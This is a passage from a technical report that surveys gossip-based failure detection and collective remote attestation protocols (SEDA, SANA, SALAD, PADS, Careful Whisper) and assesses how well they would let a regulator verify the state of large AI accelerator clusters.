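2. If no reply arrives in time, it asks a few other members to ping the same machine and pass back any answer. This avoids blaming the machine for a fault on the direct path.
3. If there is still no answer, it marks the machine as suspected and spreads the suspicion by gossip.
4. If the suspect answers a ping before a deadline, the group clears it. Otherwise the group declares it failed.

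Members add the news to pings and replies they already send, so spreading it takes no extra messages. The expected load on each member does not grow with the size of the group.

When nearly all members are healthy, the expected time until one of them first notices a failure is about 1.6 periods, whether the group has 100 members or 100,000. Gossip then spreads the news to everyone else in a time that grows with the logarithm of the group's size. The suspicion step delays declaring a failure but reduces false alarms.

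SWIM's guaranteed detection time is much longer than its average. Each member checks the others in a shuffled order and is guaranteed to detect a failure through its own checks within twice as many periods as the group has members. With 100,000 members and one-second periods, that is almost 56 hours.

Software developers have kept building on SWIM. HashiCorp's *Making Gossip More Robust with Lifeguard* describes extensions to SWIM, for three of the company's tools for running groups of servers, that cut false reports of failure by a factor of 50 and detect real failures sooner. The cloud company Fly.io uses SWIM to manage the membership of Corrosion, its system for distributing data about its machines and services. According to QCon London's *Fast Eventual Consistency inside Corrosion, Distributed System Powering Fly.io* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, 99 percent of updates spread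 within one second.

An AI cluster of 100,000 servers would be considerably larger than Fly.io's network, which has thousands. In theory, the larger size would slow gossip only slightly, because a network 20 times the size needs only about three more rounds of push-pull. But Corrosion's one-second figure is for distributing operating data and doesn't include collecting or checking hardware evidence.

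Fast spreading can also trigger a bug everywhere almost at once, as happened at Fly.io on 1 September 2024. sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Corrosion* (2025) quotes the company's account of what it considers its worst outage. A server came online with a new configuration option, and Corrosion distributed the update as intended. But the proxies, which direct users' requests to the right server, had a bug in the code that handled the update. Within a few seconds every proxy had frozen, and no requests could reach customers' applications.

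### The assumption of honest relays

The theorems describe how fast copies of a message multiply, and a false message multiplies as fast as a true one. Karp and colleagues study failures in which machines miss calls or crash and forget what they have received. They leave Byzantine failures to other researchers. In those failures, a machine can behave in any way, including sending false messages.

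SWIM has the same limit. A reply to a ping shows that a machine is responding, but not what firmware it runs. In the basic version, members remove a machine from their lists when another member reports that it has failed.

The round counts also assume that every relay passes on what it receives, and a relay can drop even signed evidence.

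## Relayed attestation in networks of small devices

Researchers first relayed attestations in networks of small, cheap devices such as sensors, factory controllers and drones. These networks can have thousands of devices, and each can often communicate only with others nearby. An owner who wants to check every device therefore needs the devices to relay one another's messages. Researchers call this collective attestation, or swarm attestation.

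The hardware is much simpler than a server's TEE. Typically, a device keeps its attestation code in read-only memory, and a small circuit lets only that code read the device's secret keys. The verifier usually works for the network's owner, and the expected attacker is a software adversary, such as malware that has infected some of the devices.

### SEDA: counting up a tree

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, published the first scheme for attesting a whole swarm. When a device joins, it exchanges certificates with its neighbours, records what software each should be running and agrees a secret key with each. An attestation run then works as follows:

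1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device.
2. That device gives the run an identifying number and contacts its neighbours, which contact theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour it hears from as its parent and takes part only once. The links between parents and children form a tree.
3. Each device measures its own software and sends the measurement to its parent, which compares it with the expected one.
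4. Each device also sends its parent two totals: how many devices below it took part, and how many of those passed.
5. The device at the top signs the final totals along with its own measurement and the nonce. The verifier accepts the swarm only if every device took part and passed.

Each report from child to parent carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with their shared key can compute.

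Each device sends two totals instead of a list, so its report stays the same size however large the swarm is. The time for a run depends mainly on the depth of the tree. In simulations of a million devices with 24 MHz processors, a run took less than two seconds. When devices formed a single chain, the time grew in proportion to the number of devices.

The totals show how many devices failed, but not which ones. Asokan and colleagues describe one extension that adds the identifiers of the failed devices and another that checks only a random sample. For a swarm of about 100,000 devices, they calculate that sampling 9 percent gives a result accurate to within 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is enough to estimate the share of healthy devices, but a regulator looking for a single altered machine would miss it 91 percent of the time.

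The verifier also never receives measurements from the devices below the top one. It receives an attestation result that combines many smaller results, and each parent's verdict affects the total. Anyone who extracts one device's keys can falsify the result for that device and for every device below it.

### SANA: combining signatures

A year later, *SANA*, by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, removed the need to trust the relays in the middle of the tree. Each prover signs a statement about its own software, and the relays merge the signatures into one.

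Each device *i* has a secret number xᵢ and a public key g^(xᵢ), where g is a fixed value that everyone knows. All healthy devices sign the same message M, which contains a fingerprint of the approved software and the verifier's nonce. Device *i*'s signature is H(M)^(xᵢ), where H converts the message into a form suitable for this arithmetic. When a relay multiplies signatures together, the exponents add up:

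H(M)^(x₁) · H(M)^(x₂) · H(M)^(x₃) = H(M)^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Multiplying the public keys gives g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). A mathematical operation called a pairing lets the verifier confirm that both products have the same exponent without learning it. So one 32-byte signature can cover any number of healthy devices, and anyone with the combined public key can check it. The relays cannot forge a signature because they hold none of the secret numbers.

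A device with unapproved software signs a different message containing its actual measurement. The final report identifies each such device and its software, so it gets longer as more devices fail attestation.

Missing devices are a bigger problem. If one signature is absent, the combined signature no longer matches the combined public key. A verifier can remove the missing devices' keys from the calculation if it can identify those devices, but the basic protocol assumes that every device responds. A single offline machine, or a relay that drops one signature, could therefore make the check fail for the whole network, though neither could make a bad device pass.

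In a simulation with more powerful machines as relays, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds. Signing probably took most of that time, since Ambrosin and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds for one signature on a small device. A signature took 8 milliseconds on a cloud server.

### Why trees fail when links change

In a tree, each device has only one path to the verifier, so if a link breaks during a run, the verifier loses the reports from every device below it. Asokan and colleagues therefore assume that the links stay the same until the run ends. They suggest that if a parent and child move apart, other devices could carry messages between them, which would add traffic.

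Kohnhäuser (2019), in *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems*, explains why tree-based attestation may not work for fast-moving devices such as drones. A parent and child can soon be several hops apart, and the longer route between them may also break. If the network is constantly split into separate groups, some devices cannot join the tree.

*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes an earlier design that did not depend on fixed links. Each device stored the attestation result, so moving devices could pass it on when they met. The results for 4,000 devices fit into one kilobyte.

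The case against trees is weaker in a data centre, where the cables stay in place. Servers fail, but the operator can build a new tree for the next run. If a regulator can contact only one machine in a fixed cluster, a tree could probably collect all the attestations with less traffic than gossip. Gossip makes more sense when machines often drop out, or when the regulator doesn't know in advance which machine it can reach.

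### SALAD: swapping proofs

*SALAD* (Kohnhäuser, Büscher and Katzenbeisser, 2018) replaced the tree with exchanges between devices that happen to meet. The owner gives any device a signed request that lists the acceptable software. Each device that receives the request checks itself and, if it passes, produces a proof using a key it shares only with the owner. When two devices meet, they compare lists of the proofs they hold, and each gives the other any it is missing. The owner can later collect the proofs from any device.

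Because every device has its own key, someone who breaks into one device cannot produce proofs for the others. However, the report grows with the number of devices. With 128-bit proofs, a report on 1,000 devices takes up about 16 kilobytes, so one on 100,000 would take up about 1.6 megabytes.

Devices can merge proofs with XOR, an operation on bits in which two identical values cancel out. If one device holds a merged proof for devices 1, 2 and 3, and another holds one for devices 1, 2 and 4, combining them cancels the proofs for 1 and 2 and leaves only those for 3 and 4. Devices therefore have to keep merged proofs separate when they cover some of the same devices, and merging reduces traffic by at most 40 percent.

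Kohnhäuser simulated 3,000 devices with a 50-metre radio range, moving around a square with 5-kilometre sides. The best time for the owner to collect the report was about 20 minutes after the start.

### PADS: two bits per device

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) uses a much smaller record that devices can merge even when their records overlap. Each device needs two extra pieces of hardware, a clock that software cannot change and a trigger that starts the attestation code without letting the operating system interrupt it. All devices share a secret key, and a secret starting value from which each calculates the same schedule of checks. Malware cannot predict the schedule, so it cannot remove itself just before a check and return afterwards.

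One attestation has five steps:

1. At the scheduled time, every device measures its software and compares the result with a list of approved measurements stored on the device.
2. It enters its own result in a record that has two bits for each device in the network. The code 00 means compromised, 10 means healthy and 11 means unknown. At this point, every entry except its own is 11.
3. It broadcasts the record at regular intervals, together with the time of the check, a current timestamp and a MAC made with the shared key.
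4. A device that receives a broadcast checks the MAC and the timestamp. It then compares the two records entry by entry and keeps the lower value each time.
5. After allowing time for the records to spread, the verifier reads the record of any one healthy device.

In symbols, if xᵢ[k] is device *i*'s entry for device *k*, the update after hearing from device *j* is:

new xᵢ[k] = min(xᵢ[k], xⱼ[k])

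Read as binary numbers, the three codes are 0, 2 and 3. Taking the minimum means any result replaces "unknown", and "compromised" replaces "healthy". Because PADS never uses the code 01, the minimum is the same as a bitwise AND, which even a very simple processor can do quickly.

The order in which records arrive doesn't matter, and neither do duplicates. Overlapping records, which cause a lot of trouble in SALAD, are harmless here.

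### A merge by hand

In an example network of four devices, A, C and D are healthy and B is compromised. Each record lists the entries for A, B, C and D in that order. To keep the example short, we assume the devices communicate in pairs.

| | A's record | B's record | C's record | D's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the self-check | 10 11 11 11 | 11 00 11 11 | 11 11 10 11 | 11 11 11 10 |
| A and B meet | 10 00 11 11 | 10 00 11 11 | 11 11 10 11 | 11 11 11 10 |
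| B and C meet | 10 00 11 11 | 10 00 10 11 | 10 00 10 11 | 11 11 11 10 |
| C and D meet | 10 00 11 11 | 10 00 10 11 | 10 00 10 10 | 10 00 10 10 |

When A and B meet, the entry for A is 10 in one record and 11 in the other, so both records end up with 10. The entry for B is 11 in A's record and 00 in B's, so both end up with 00. Neither device has information about C or D, so those entries remain 11.

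After three meetings, a verifier who queries D gets the state of all four devices, while one who queries A gets nothing about C and D. Both records are correct, but A's is incomplete until A meets a device that has the missing states.

D has the correct state of A even though the two never met and the information travelled through B, which is compromised. PADS can allow this because B's protected code, which the malware cannot change, builds the record and computes the MAC. The malware could still stop B from broadcasting. In that case B might remain "unknown" in everyone else's record, and A's result would have to reach D by another route.

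### How fast PADS spreads

Ambrosin and colleagues simulated networks of 128 to 8,196 devices moving along random paths. Each device had a 250-kilobit-per-second radio with a maximum range of 75 metres and broadcast its records every 500 milliseconds. With 8,196 devices, 95 percent of them learned the state of at least 95 percent of the reachable devices in less than 70 seconds on average.

Seventy seconds is 140 broadcast intervals, while push-pull gossip would need only about 11 rounds for the same number of machines if every machine could contact every other. The PADS devices could reach only others within radio range. The simulated area grew with the number of devices, starting at one square kilometre for 128, so a device had about two others in range on average. Much of the information probably spread because the devices moved.

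The 95 percent target also allows a record to lack entries for about 410 of 8,196 reachable devices. At the same rate, a record for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could lack 5,000.

For *n* devices, each PADS message is 2n + 224 bits long. The 224 bits consist of a 160-bit MAC and two 32-bit times.

| Devices | Message size | Time to send at 250 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,196 | 16,616 bits (about 2 kB) | 0.07 seconds |
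| 100,000 | 200,224 bits (about 25 kB) | 0.8 seconds |

With 100,000 devices, sending one record over these radios would take longer than the interval between broadcasts.

Ambrosin and colleagues also compared PADS with SANA on fixed trees of up to about 16,000 devices. PADS was faster, but the test favored it because 60 percent of the devices were compromised, which makes SANA's reports much longer, and because PADS had to inform only 95 percent of the devices.

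### How well researchers have proved these designs secure

The four designs give the verifier different things to check.

| | Route | What the verifier receives | Keys that protect the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Tree | Totals of devices that took part and passed | Keys shared between neighbours, and the top device's signing key |
| SANA | Tree | One combined signature and a list of failures | Each prover's own key |
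| SALAD | Exchanges between devices that meet | A list of healthy devices, with proofs | Each prover's own key |
| PADS | Broadcasts to devices in range | Two bits per device | One key shared by all devices |

Asokan and colleagues sketch a security proof for SEDA. They assume that malware cannot change the code that measures a device, so an infected device will produce the wrong measurement. To hide this, the attacker has to forge a MAC or signature on either a false measurement or false totals. If the cryptography is sound, the attacker's chance of success is negligible.

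In their proof sketch for SANA, Ambrosin and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who controls every relay and has physically broken into some of the provers. Even this attacker cannot make a compromised prover pass attestation unless that prover's hardware is among those broken into. They also give a separate formal proof for the signature method.

The security argument for PADS is less formal. Its paper defines security mathematically but argues in prose that several types of attacker would fail, and it relies on an earlier paper for the security of the self-check. Kohnhäuser's argument for SALAD is also in prose.

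Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 protocols, including these four. They found that earlier work had defined security informally and case by case, which makes it hard to compare the protocols' guarantees. They proposed nine common properties. One concerns who can start an attestation, and the other eight the results, including how much detail they give and whether all the reports describe the same moment.

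Ahmadi and colleagues then expressed these properties in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. They used it to analyse one protocol, SIMPLE+ (2020), but not the other 39, which include all four in the table. They also point out that in PADS, the person who reads the record treats a prover as the trusted party.

### Newer work

PADS records the state of each device at the last check, so a device infected with malware a minute later still appears healthy until the next check. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, which *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) examines.

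*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a central service. Many owners already manage their devices through a cloud company, which could also run the attestations, but they may not trust the company's administrators. In this design, the cloud service attests the devices for the owner but cannot access them without the owner's authorisation. The owner and the devices also agree new encryption keys during each attestation. ESAU doesn't use gossip, but a regulator would face the same problem of using an intermediary without trusting it.

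Gossip has also moved from small devices to machines with full TEEs, in Careful Whisper.

### What changes for AI accelerators

The published times for PADS depend heavily on slow radios and moving devices, so they are a poor guide to its speed in a data centre. On a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a 25-kilobyte record would take about 20 microseconds to send. If the machines could all contact one another, the total time would depend far more on the number of gossip rounds and the interval between them than on the data rate.

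The record is so small because it contains results instead of evidence. At one kilobyte per machine, the evidence would take up about 4,000 times as much space. Without it, a regulator would have to trust the chip's own comparison with the approved list, as well as every machine that had since merged the record.

The fixed schedule in PADS would be useful to a regulator because every device checks itself at the same time, which gives the record a clear date, and nobody has to send each machine a nonce. But TEEs without a trusted clock would need extra hardware to follow the schedule.

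All four designs also assume that the network's owner is honest. In SANA, for example, the owner authorises the verifier, lists the approved software and supplies the combined public key. An AI company under inspection could not be allowed these powers, so the regulator would have to take them over or share them with the chip manufacturer.

The PADS paper leaves physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for an owner worried about malware but not for a regulator inspecting the owner. If all the chips shared one key, extracting it from any one of them would be enough to forge records for the whole cluster.

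Ambrosin and colleagues suggest giving each PADS device its own key if hardware attacks are a concern. They avoided this in their tests because a signature can take a thousand times as long as a MAC on a small device, but servers could easily handle the extra computation. Separate keys would show which machine sent a record, but not whether its entries for the other machines were true.

SANA and SALAD avoid that weakness because each prover's own key protects its result until it reaches the verifier. SANA probably suits a regulator better, since anyone can check its signatures, while checking SALAD's proofs requires the secret keys. But SANA needs a special type of signature, so accelerators whose attestation keys produce only ordinary signatures would need a hardware or firmware change to use it.

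## Careful Whisper: passing trust from one attested machine to the next

Careful Whisper spreads trust by gossip among machines with full TEEs. Unlike the designs for small devices, which all depend on an owner to decide which software counts as healthy, it has no such owner. Kocaoğullar and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, Amazon Web Services and Arm published it in July 2025. They don't discuss regulators or AI accelerators, but their design comes closer than any other published one to letting a verifier read the state of a whole cluster from one machine.

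A Cambridge doctoral thesis from two months earlier, *Establishing trust in confidential computation and communication systems* (2025), also presents the protocol. No one seems to have replicated the protocol independently or tested it on real hardware so far. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) cites it as an example of a peer-to-peer network but does not test it.

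### What each machine keeps

Every machine has a unique ID and a trusted-nodes list. Each entry on the list pairs another machine's ID with a "policy", which here means a record of a past check. The policy contains the criteria that the machine met when another machine attested it, and can include the time of the attestation or an expiry date. Machine A "trusts" machine B if A's list has a valid entry for B.

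Policies matter because machines may have different requirements. If A requires newer firmware than B does, the fact that C passed B's check is not enough for A. With the policy attached, A can compare B's criteria with its own, if both machines encode them in the same way. Kocaoğullar and colleagues leave the format open, and suggest either a special-purpose language or a fixed list of criteria and permitted values.

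The list normally stays in the TEE's protected memory. If it gets too long, the machine can encrypt it with a key that never leaves the TEE and store it outside. The simulation assumes 128 bytes per entry, so a list of 100,000 machines would take up 12.8 megabytes. Half of each entry is space for a signature, which the basic protocol does not use but an extension that defends against hardware adversaries does.

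### A meeting between two machines

Suppose B and C have already attested each other, and A has just joined with an empty list. When A meets B, they go through four stages:

1. Connect: A and B open an encrypted channel between their TEEs. Each sends its ID, the attestation systems it supports and a compressed summary of its trusted-nodes list.
2. Verify: A looks for B on its list. B is not there, so A has to attest it.
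3. Attest: A picks an attestation system that both machines support, and sends a nonce if that system needs one. B returns its evidence and A checks it. If B passes, A adds B to its list with a policy. If B fails, or the machines have no system in common, the exchange ends.
4. Sync: B compares its own list with A's summary and sends the entries that A seems to lack. Here that is the entry for C, which A adds if it has not expired.

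The machines then swap roles. B looks for A on its list, attests it, and receives any entries that B lacks.

| | On A's list | On B's list | On C's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A joins | Nobody | C | B |
| After A meets B | B, C | A, C | B |
| After A meets C | B, C | A, C | A, B |

A now trusts C without having contacted it. When they meet, A finds C on its list and goes straight to Sync. C has no entry for A, so C must attest A. That makes five attestations among the three machines, compared with six if each had attested both of the others. If C had met B again before meeting A, C would have received A's entry from B, and the total would have been four.

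What B sends A about C is an attestation result, without C's evidence, so A cannot repeat the check.

### Comparing lists with a Bloom filter

The summary that machines exchange in Connect is a Bloom filter, a row of bits (512 in the simulation) that all start at 0. To add an entry, a machine runs the ID and policy through three hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1.

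To check whether A has a certain entry, B calculates the same three positions and looks them up in A's filter. If any of the bits is 0, A does not have the entry. If all three are 1, A probably has it, but other entries may have set those bits. In that case, B wrongly leaves out an entry that A needs, and A misses a chance to learn about a machine that passed attestation. Such a false positive cannot make A trust a machine that nobody attested.

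### Why A should believe B

Kocaoğullar and colleagues argue for transitive trust roughly as follows. Once machine A has successfully attested machine B, A can trust B completely. B has either attested machine C or received C's entry from another machine that B trusts. A can therefore rely on B's account of C without attesting C itself. The same reasoning extends to chains of any length.

This argument also depends on attested relays reporting truthfully. The whole protocol runs inside the TEE, and the argument assumes that a software adversary cannot change the code or the list there and that the code has no vulnerabilities. Under these assumptions, a relay can pass on only entries that it made itself or received from other such relays.

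Whether a machine reports truthfully then depends on its program, and attestation alone does not establish it. Imamura makes a similar point about networks in which every machine runs the same program but plays a different role. A matching measurement shows which program a machine runs. To trust what the machine reports about its role, a verifier must also know from the source code that the program reports roles faithfully. In an accelerator cluster, a GPU's own evidence would not be enough. Somebody would also have to inspect the relay program, and A's attestation of B would have to cover that program.

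A also needs to know what measurement to expect from B's relay program. Imamura explains why this is awkward when two different programs check each other. If each contains the other's fingerprint, changing the first means updating the fingerprint stored in the second. That update changes the second program's own fingerprint, so the first must be updated again, and so on forever.

The simplest solution is to run the same program on every machine, so that each can read its own measurement and expect the same from the others. This would suit a cluster with one operator, although machines with the old and new versions would reject each other during a gradual update. Imamura proposes instead that each program carry enough data to reconstruct the others' source code and compute their measurements. In a test on two Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, this took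 about 6.9 seconds because each had to rebuild the other's software image, which would take longer for larger programs.

### The case against transitive trust

Computer scientists objected to transitive trust long before Careful Whisper. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) complained that transitive trust lets B add to what A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) points out that A could end up trusting a party it believes to be an attacker, just because B trusts that party.

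In the definition Christianson uses, A trusts B about a statement if A believes the statement whenever A believes that B has made it. This trust is justified if B is competent (its beliefs on the matter are right) and honest (it states what it believes). A relay could fail on either count. For example, a relay with an outdated list of approved firmware could honestly pass on a wrong result.

Christianson also shows how a proof that trust is transitive can go wrong. A hears a statement from C and reasons that B, who trusts C, would believe it. Since A considers B competent, A concludes that the statement is true. But C may have meant something different to B, or told B something else, so A cannot infer what B would believe. Careful Whisper avoids this mistake because B itself tells A which machines it trusts.

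Christianson also suggests an exception that fits Careful Whisper well, in which A has certified B's code and personally loaded it onto tamper-proof hardware. A is then arguably not trusting B at all, because no risk remains. Attestation is meant to put A in roughly this position remotely. Passing trust along a chain is harmless if the hardware and code are as good as Kocaoğullar and colleagues assume, but otherwise A takes on a risk from every relay in the chain.

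Policies address part of the objection, since A can reject an entry whose criteria are too weak. But the protocol does not require an entry to name the machine that made the check or the machines that passed it on, so A may be unable to tell how many relays it depends on or to exclude one it does not trust.

### Bridging two attestation systems

Suppose A supports only Intel's attestation system, C supports only AMD's, and B supports both. B can exchange attestations with A and C, then give each the entry for the other. If A and C then meet, they skip Attest and go straight to Sync, even though neither could have checked the other. If they meet before B has passed on the entries, the exchange fails.

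Kocaoğullar and colleagues also apply this reasoning to machines that are temporarily unreachable. If A cannot attest C, it can still get C's entry from a machine that attested C earlier.

Bridging makes policies harder to use, because A has to interpret criteria for a type of machine it cannot attest. It could also create a bottleneck if only a few machines in a cluster supported both systems, because all trust between the two groups would have to start with them. None of the published simulations mixes attestation systems, so it is unclear how much this would slow the protocol down.

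### What the simulation tested

Kocaoğullar and colleagues wrote a simulator in Python and ran it with 20, 50, 100 and 200 machines. They used four network shapes:

| Network | Construction | Average links per machine, for 200 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Each pair of machines has a 5 percent chance of a link | 10 |
| Watts–Strogatz | Each machine links to its 4 nearest neighbours, then about a tenth of the links move to random machines | 4 |
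| Barabási–Albert | Each new machine links to 2 others, favouring those that already have many links | About 4 |
| Complete | Every machine links to every other | 199 |

The simulator did five runs of 500 rounds for every combination of size and shape. In each round, it picked 100 pairs of linked machines at random, with repeats allowed, and let each pair run the protocol. The paper compares Careful Whisper with a version that sends complete lists instead of Bloom filters, and with a "naive" version in which machines trust only those they have attested themselves.

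Trust spread quickly in all four network shapes, and almost as quickly with Bloom filters as with complete lists. The main exception was the Erdős–Rényi network, especially at smaller sizes, where the average machine ended up trusting just under 90 percent of the others.

Kocaoğullar and colleagues attribute this plateau to limited connectivity, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Connecting 20 machines into a single network takes at least 19 links, but a 5 percent chance of a link between each pair produces an average of only 9.5. Some machines were probably cut off from the rest, and no gossip protocol could have reached them.

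The naive version did much worse, but in the three sparse shapes this was partly because the set-up let machines attest only their direct neighbours. A machine with four links could never trust more than about 2 percent of a 200-machine network. Machines in a data centre can usually message any other machine, so the complete network is a fairer comparison.

A complete network of 200 machines has 19,900 possible pairs, and 500 rounds produce 50,000 meetings. About 8 percent of pairs should never meet, so even the naive version should reach about 92 percent by the end. Gossip is far quicker and should carry one machine's entry to the other 199 in about 12 rounds on average.

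### What 0.158 seconds and 21.5 KiB measure

The paper's abstract reports 0.158 seconds and 21.5 KiB (about 22,000 bytes) per round for a 200-machine network. The 0.158 seconds is how long the simulator took to compute the round, so it includes neither network delay nor real attestations. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.18 seconds for one real attestation, more than seven times as long as the simulator took for all 100 meetings in a round.

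The 21.5 KiB figure is less clear, because the paper calls it both an average message size and the total data exchanged per round. The second reading fits the settings better. In the 100 meetings of each round, machines exchange 200 filters of 64 bytes, or 12.5 KiB. Delivering almost 39,000 entries of 128 bytes over 500 rounds adds just under 10 KiB per round, for a total of about 22 KiB.

If so, early traffic would be well above the average. In a complete network, most entries would move in the first dozen or so rounds, at several hundred KiB per round, and after that the machines would exchange little except filters. The paper also defines the figure as covering only the data for synchronising lists, so it probably leaves out the attestation evidence.

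The number of rounds is hard to extrapolate to other network sizes, because every round had 100 meetings however large the network was. A machine averaged ten meetings per round in the smallest network and one in the largest. In a cluster of 100,000, it would average one meeting every 500 rounds. The general theory of gossip, in which every machine makes a call in every round, is a better guide to speed at that scale.

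### When attestations fail

Attestations can fail because of lost packets, a restart or an unavailable verification service, so Kocaoğullar and colleagues repeated the simulation with success rates as low as 25 percent. Trust still spread at 25 percent, though more slowly, because if A fails to attest C, it may later receive C's entry from a machine that succeeded. Without gossip, a 25 percent success rate would leave the average machine in a 200-machine network trusting only about 47 percent of the others after 500 rounds.

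Careful Whisper tested failures only on the complete network, where every machine has many alternative partners. In a Barabási–Albert network, many machines have just two links, and failures on both could delay all news to or from such a machine. The simulated failures also seem to have been random, whereas a server with an expired certificate would fail every time, which gossip could not fix.

### How many checks gossip saves

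The paper's main claim is that gossip reduces the number of attestations needed. If every machine attested to every other directly, n machines would need n² − n attestations, or 39,800 for 200 machines. Kocaoğullar and colleagues calculate that Careful Whisper needs about 2n in the best case, or 400.

In the best case, machines join one at a time. Each newcomer attests one existing member, and one existing member attests it. No other machine may join until the newcomer's entry has reached every member. Kocaoğullar and colleagues accept that this is not always feasible, and that a very fragmented network could still need n² − n attestations. Adding 100,000 machines one at a time would also take about two weeks with one-second rounds of push-pull gossip.

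The simulation recorded trust, data and run time but not the number of attestations, so it does not show where between 400 and 39,800 a real network would fall. The number can be calculated for a complete network where all the machines start at once. The first machine to trust a given machine, M, must attest M directly. The second is equally likely to learn from M or from the first, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of attesting M. For the third the chance is 1 in 3, and so on.

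With 200 machines, the expected number of attestations of M is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/199 ≈ 5.9

which makes about 1,175 for the whole network. This assumes random meetings, no failures, no false positives and no expired entries, all of which would raise the number. It is still only 3 percent of the all-pairs total.

| | Attestations for 200 machines | Time at 1.18 seconds each, one after another | Attestations for 100,000 machines |
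|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine attests every other | 39,800 | 13 hours | 10 billion |
| Careful Whisper, all machines start at once | 1,175 | 23 minutes | 1.2 million |
| Careful Whisper, best case | 400 | 8 minutes | 200,000 |
| One outside verifier attests every machine | 200 | 4 minutes | 100,000 |

The times are only for comparison, since machines can attest in parallel.

Gossip therefore saves a lot of work when every machine needs to know about every other, as self-driving cars might. In DIAT (2019), an earlier design for such networks, each device also verifies others, but Kocaoğullar and colleagues point out that devices do not reuse one another's results, so the work still grows with the square of the network's size. In PASTA (also 2019), devices check themselves and jointly sign a token that lists the healthy ones, but the token contains no details of their software.

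A regulator needs only one check per machine. With 100,000 machines, Careful Whisper would take about twelve times as many checks in total. The cluster would do nearly all of them, and the regulator could attest one machine and read its list. This saves the regulator work only because the regulator accepts the cluster's verdicts.

Direct checks would not be a heavy burden either. To check 100,000 servers every 72 minutes, the interval in the network that Patidar and colleagues describe, a regulator would need about 27 attestations in progress at any time. The main benefit of gossip for a regulator is therefore its reach.

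### The Bloom filter in larger networks

Kocaoğullar and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance of a false positive in a filter with m bits, k hash functions and n entries:

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

They do not report the results for their own settings, which are 512 bits and three hash functions. These are:

| Entries on the list | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 percent |
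| 50 | 2 percent |
| 100 | 9 percent |
| 200 | 33 percent |
| 1,000 | 99 percent |

When A's list has close to 200 entries, its partners will hold back about a third of the entries it still lacks. The next partner will hold back the same entries, because all the machines use the same hash functions and the bits in A's filter stay at 1 as its list grows. A then has to attest each missing machine directly or receive an entry for it with a different policy. A could also get a missing entry after some others expire, because it then has to rebuild its filter.

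In the simulation, this made little difference to speed, probably because machines receive most of their entries in large batches early on, when their filters are still nearly empty. False positives matter more in sparse networks, where a machine may never meet the one it is missing. Kocaoğullar and colleagues found that false positives slightly slowed the spread of trust in these networks.

The same filter would stop working with thousands of accelerators. Once a machine's list had several thousand entries, practically every bit would be 1, and the machine's partners would treat its list as complete. A longer filter would solve this. The simulation used about 10 bits per entry for 50 entries. At that ratio, 100,000 machines would need a 128-kilobyte filter, about 1% of the size of the 12.8-megabyte list.

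But if the filter grew with the network, so would the amount of data exchanged. Kocaoğullar and colleagues report that this amount stays almost constant as the network grows, which depends partly on keeping every filter at 64 bytes. They also found that Bloom filters save data but require more computation, because a machine has to hash every entry on its list at each meeting. With 100,000 entries and three hash functions, that would be 300,000 hashes per meeting, probably a small load for a server. The largest network they simulated had 200 machines, so how the protocol performs with thousands of accelerators is still unknown.

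## Offline machines, old results and withdrawn trust

Support for offline machines is one of the three goals that Kocaoğullar and colleagues set for Careful Whisper. If nobody can reach machine C, A can still trust it through B, which attested C earlier. They state this formally as a result about trust in C at a time when nobody can attest it, but the rule of transitive trust has no term for time. A can conclude only that C was in an approved state when B checked it. Since then, somebody may have changed C's firmware, moved the machine to another building or taken it apart.

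Even an online machine can change right after it attests, so some gap between measurement and use is unavoidable. The recipient of a relayed status has to decide how large a gap to accept, so it needs to know when the measurement took place.

### Dating a relayed measurement

RFC 9334, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, describes three ways to date evidence: nonces, timestamps and epoch IDs.

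A verifier can use a nonce to judge how recent evidence is only if it chose the nonce and recorded the time it was sent. A relay can carry that nonce to the prover and bring back the answer, but only while the prover is online.

RFC 9334 also shows how to work out the age of a result without synchronised clocks, by adding up intervals. In its example, the prover reports how long ago it produced the evidence. An offline prover can't do that, so a relay would have to report how long it had held the result, and the reader would have to trust the relay's clock.

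Relays can't change a signed timestamp without breaking the signature. The verifier subtracts the timestamp from the current time and rejects the evidence if the difference is too large, allowing for some disagreement between clocks. A timestamp on the signature doesn't show when the machine took a measurement at boot, so RFC 9334 allows a separate timestamp for each measurement. The prover needs a clock that its owner cannot change, which many TEEs lack. If a chip's clock is protected but runs fast or slow, one live nonce exchange can establish the difference, and later evidence can use timestamps alone.

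Epoch markers, which a central distributor sends to everyone at intervals, also work when attestations are relayed. The prover needs no clock, but it must keep receiving markers.

| Method | Can a later reader date the evidence? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | No, unless the reader chose the nonce | A live path to the prover, and a record of each nonce |
| Timestamp | Yes | A protected clock in the prover, roughly in step with the reader's |
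| Epoch marker | Yes, roughly | A trusted distributor whose broadcasts reach the prover and the reader |

### Current work on epoch markers

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed IETF standard for the third method, still in draft as of July 2026. It calls the distributor the "Epoch Bell" and defines several kinds of marker, including timestamps, counters and arbitrary values. A prover can put a marker in the field that normally holds the nonce, so existing hardware could use any marker that fits. One kind is limited to 64 bytes for this reason.

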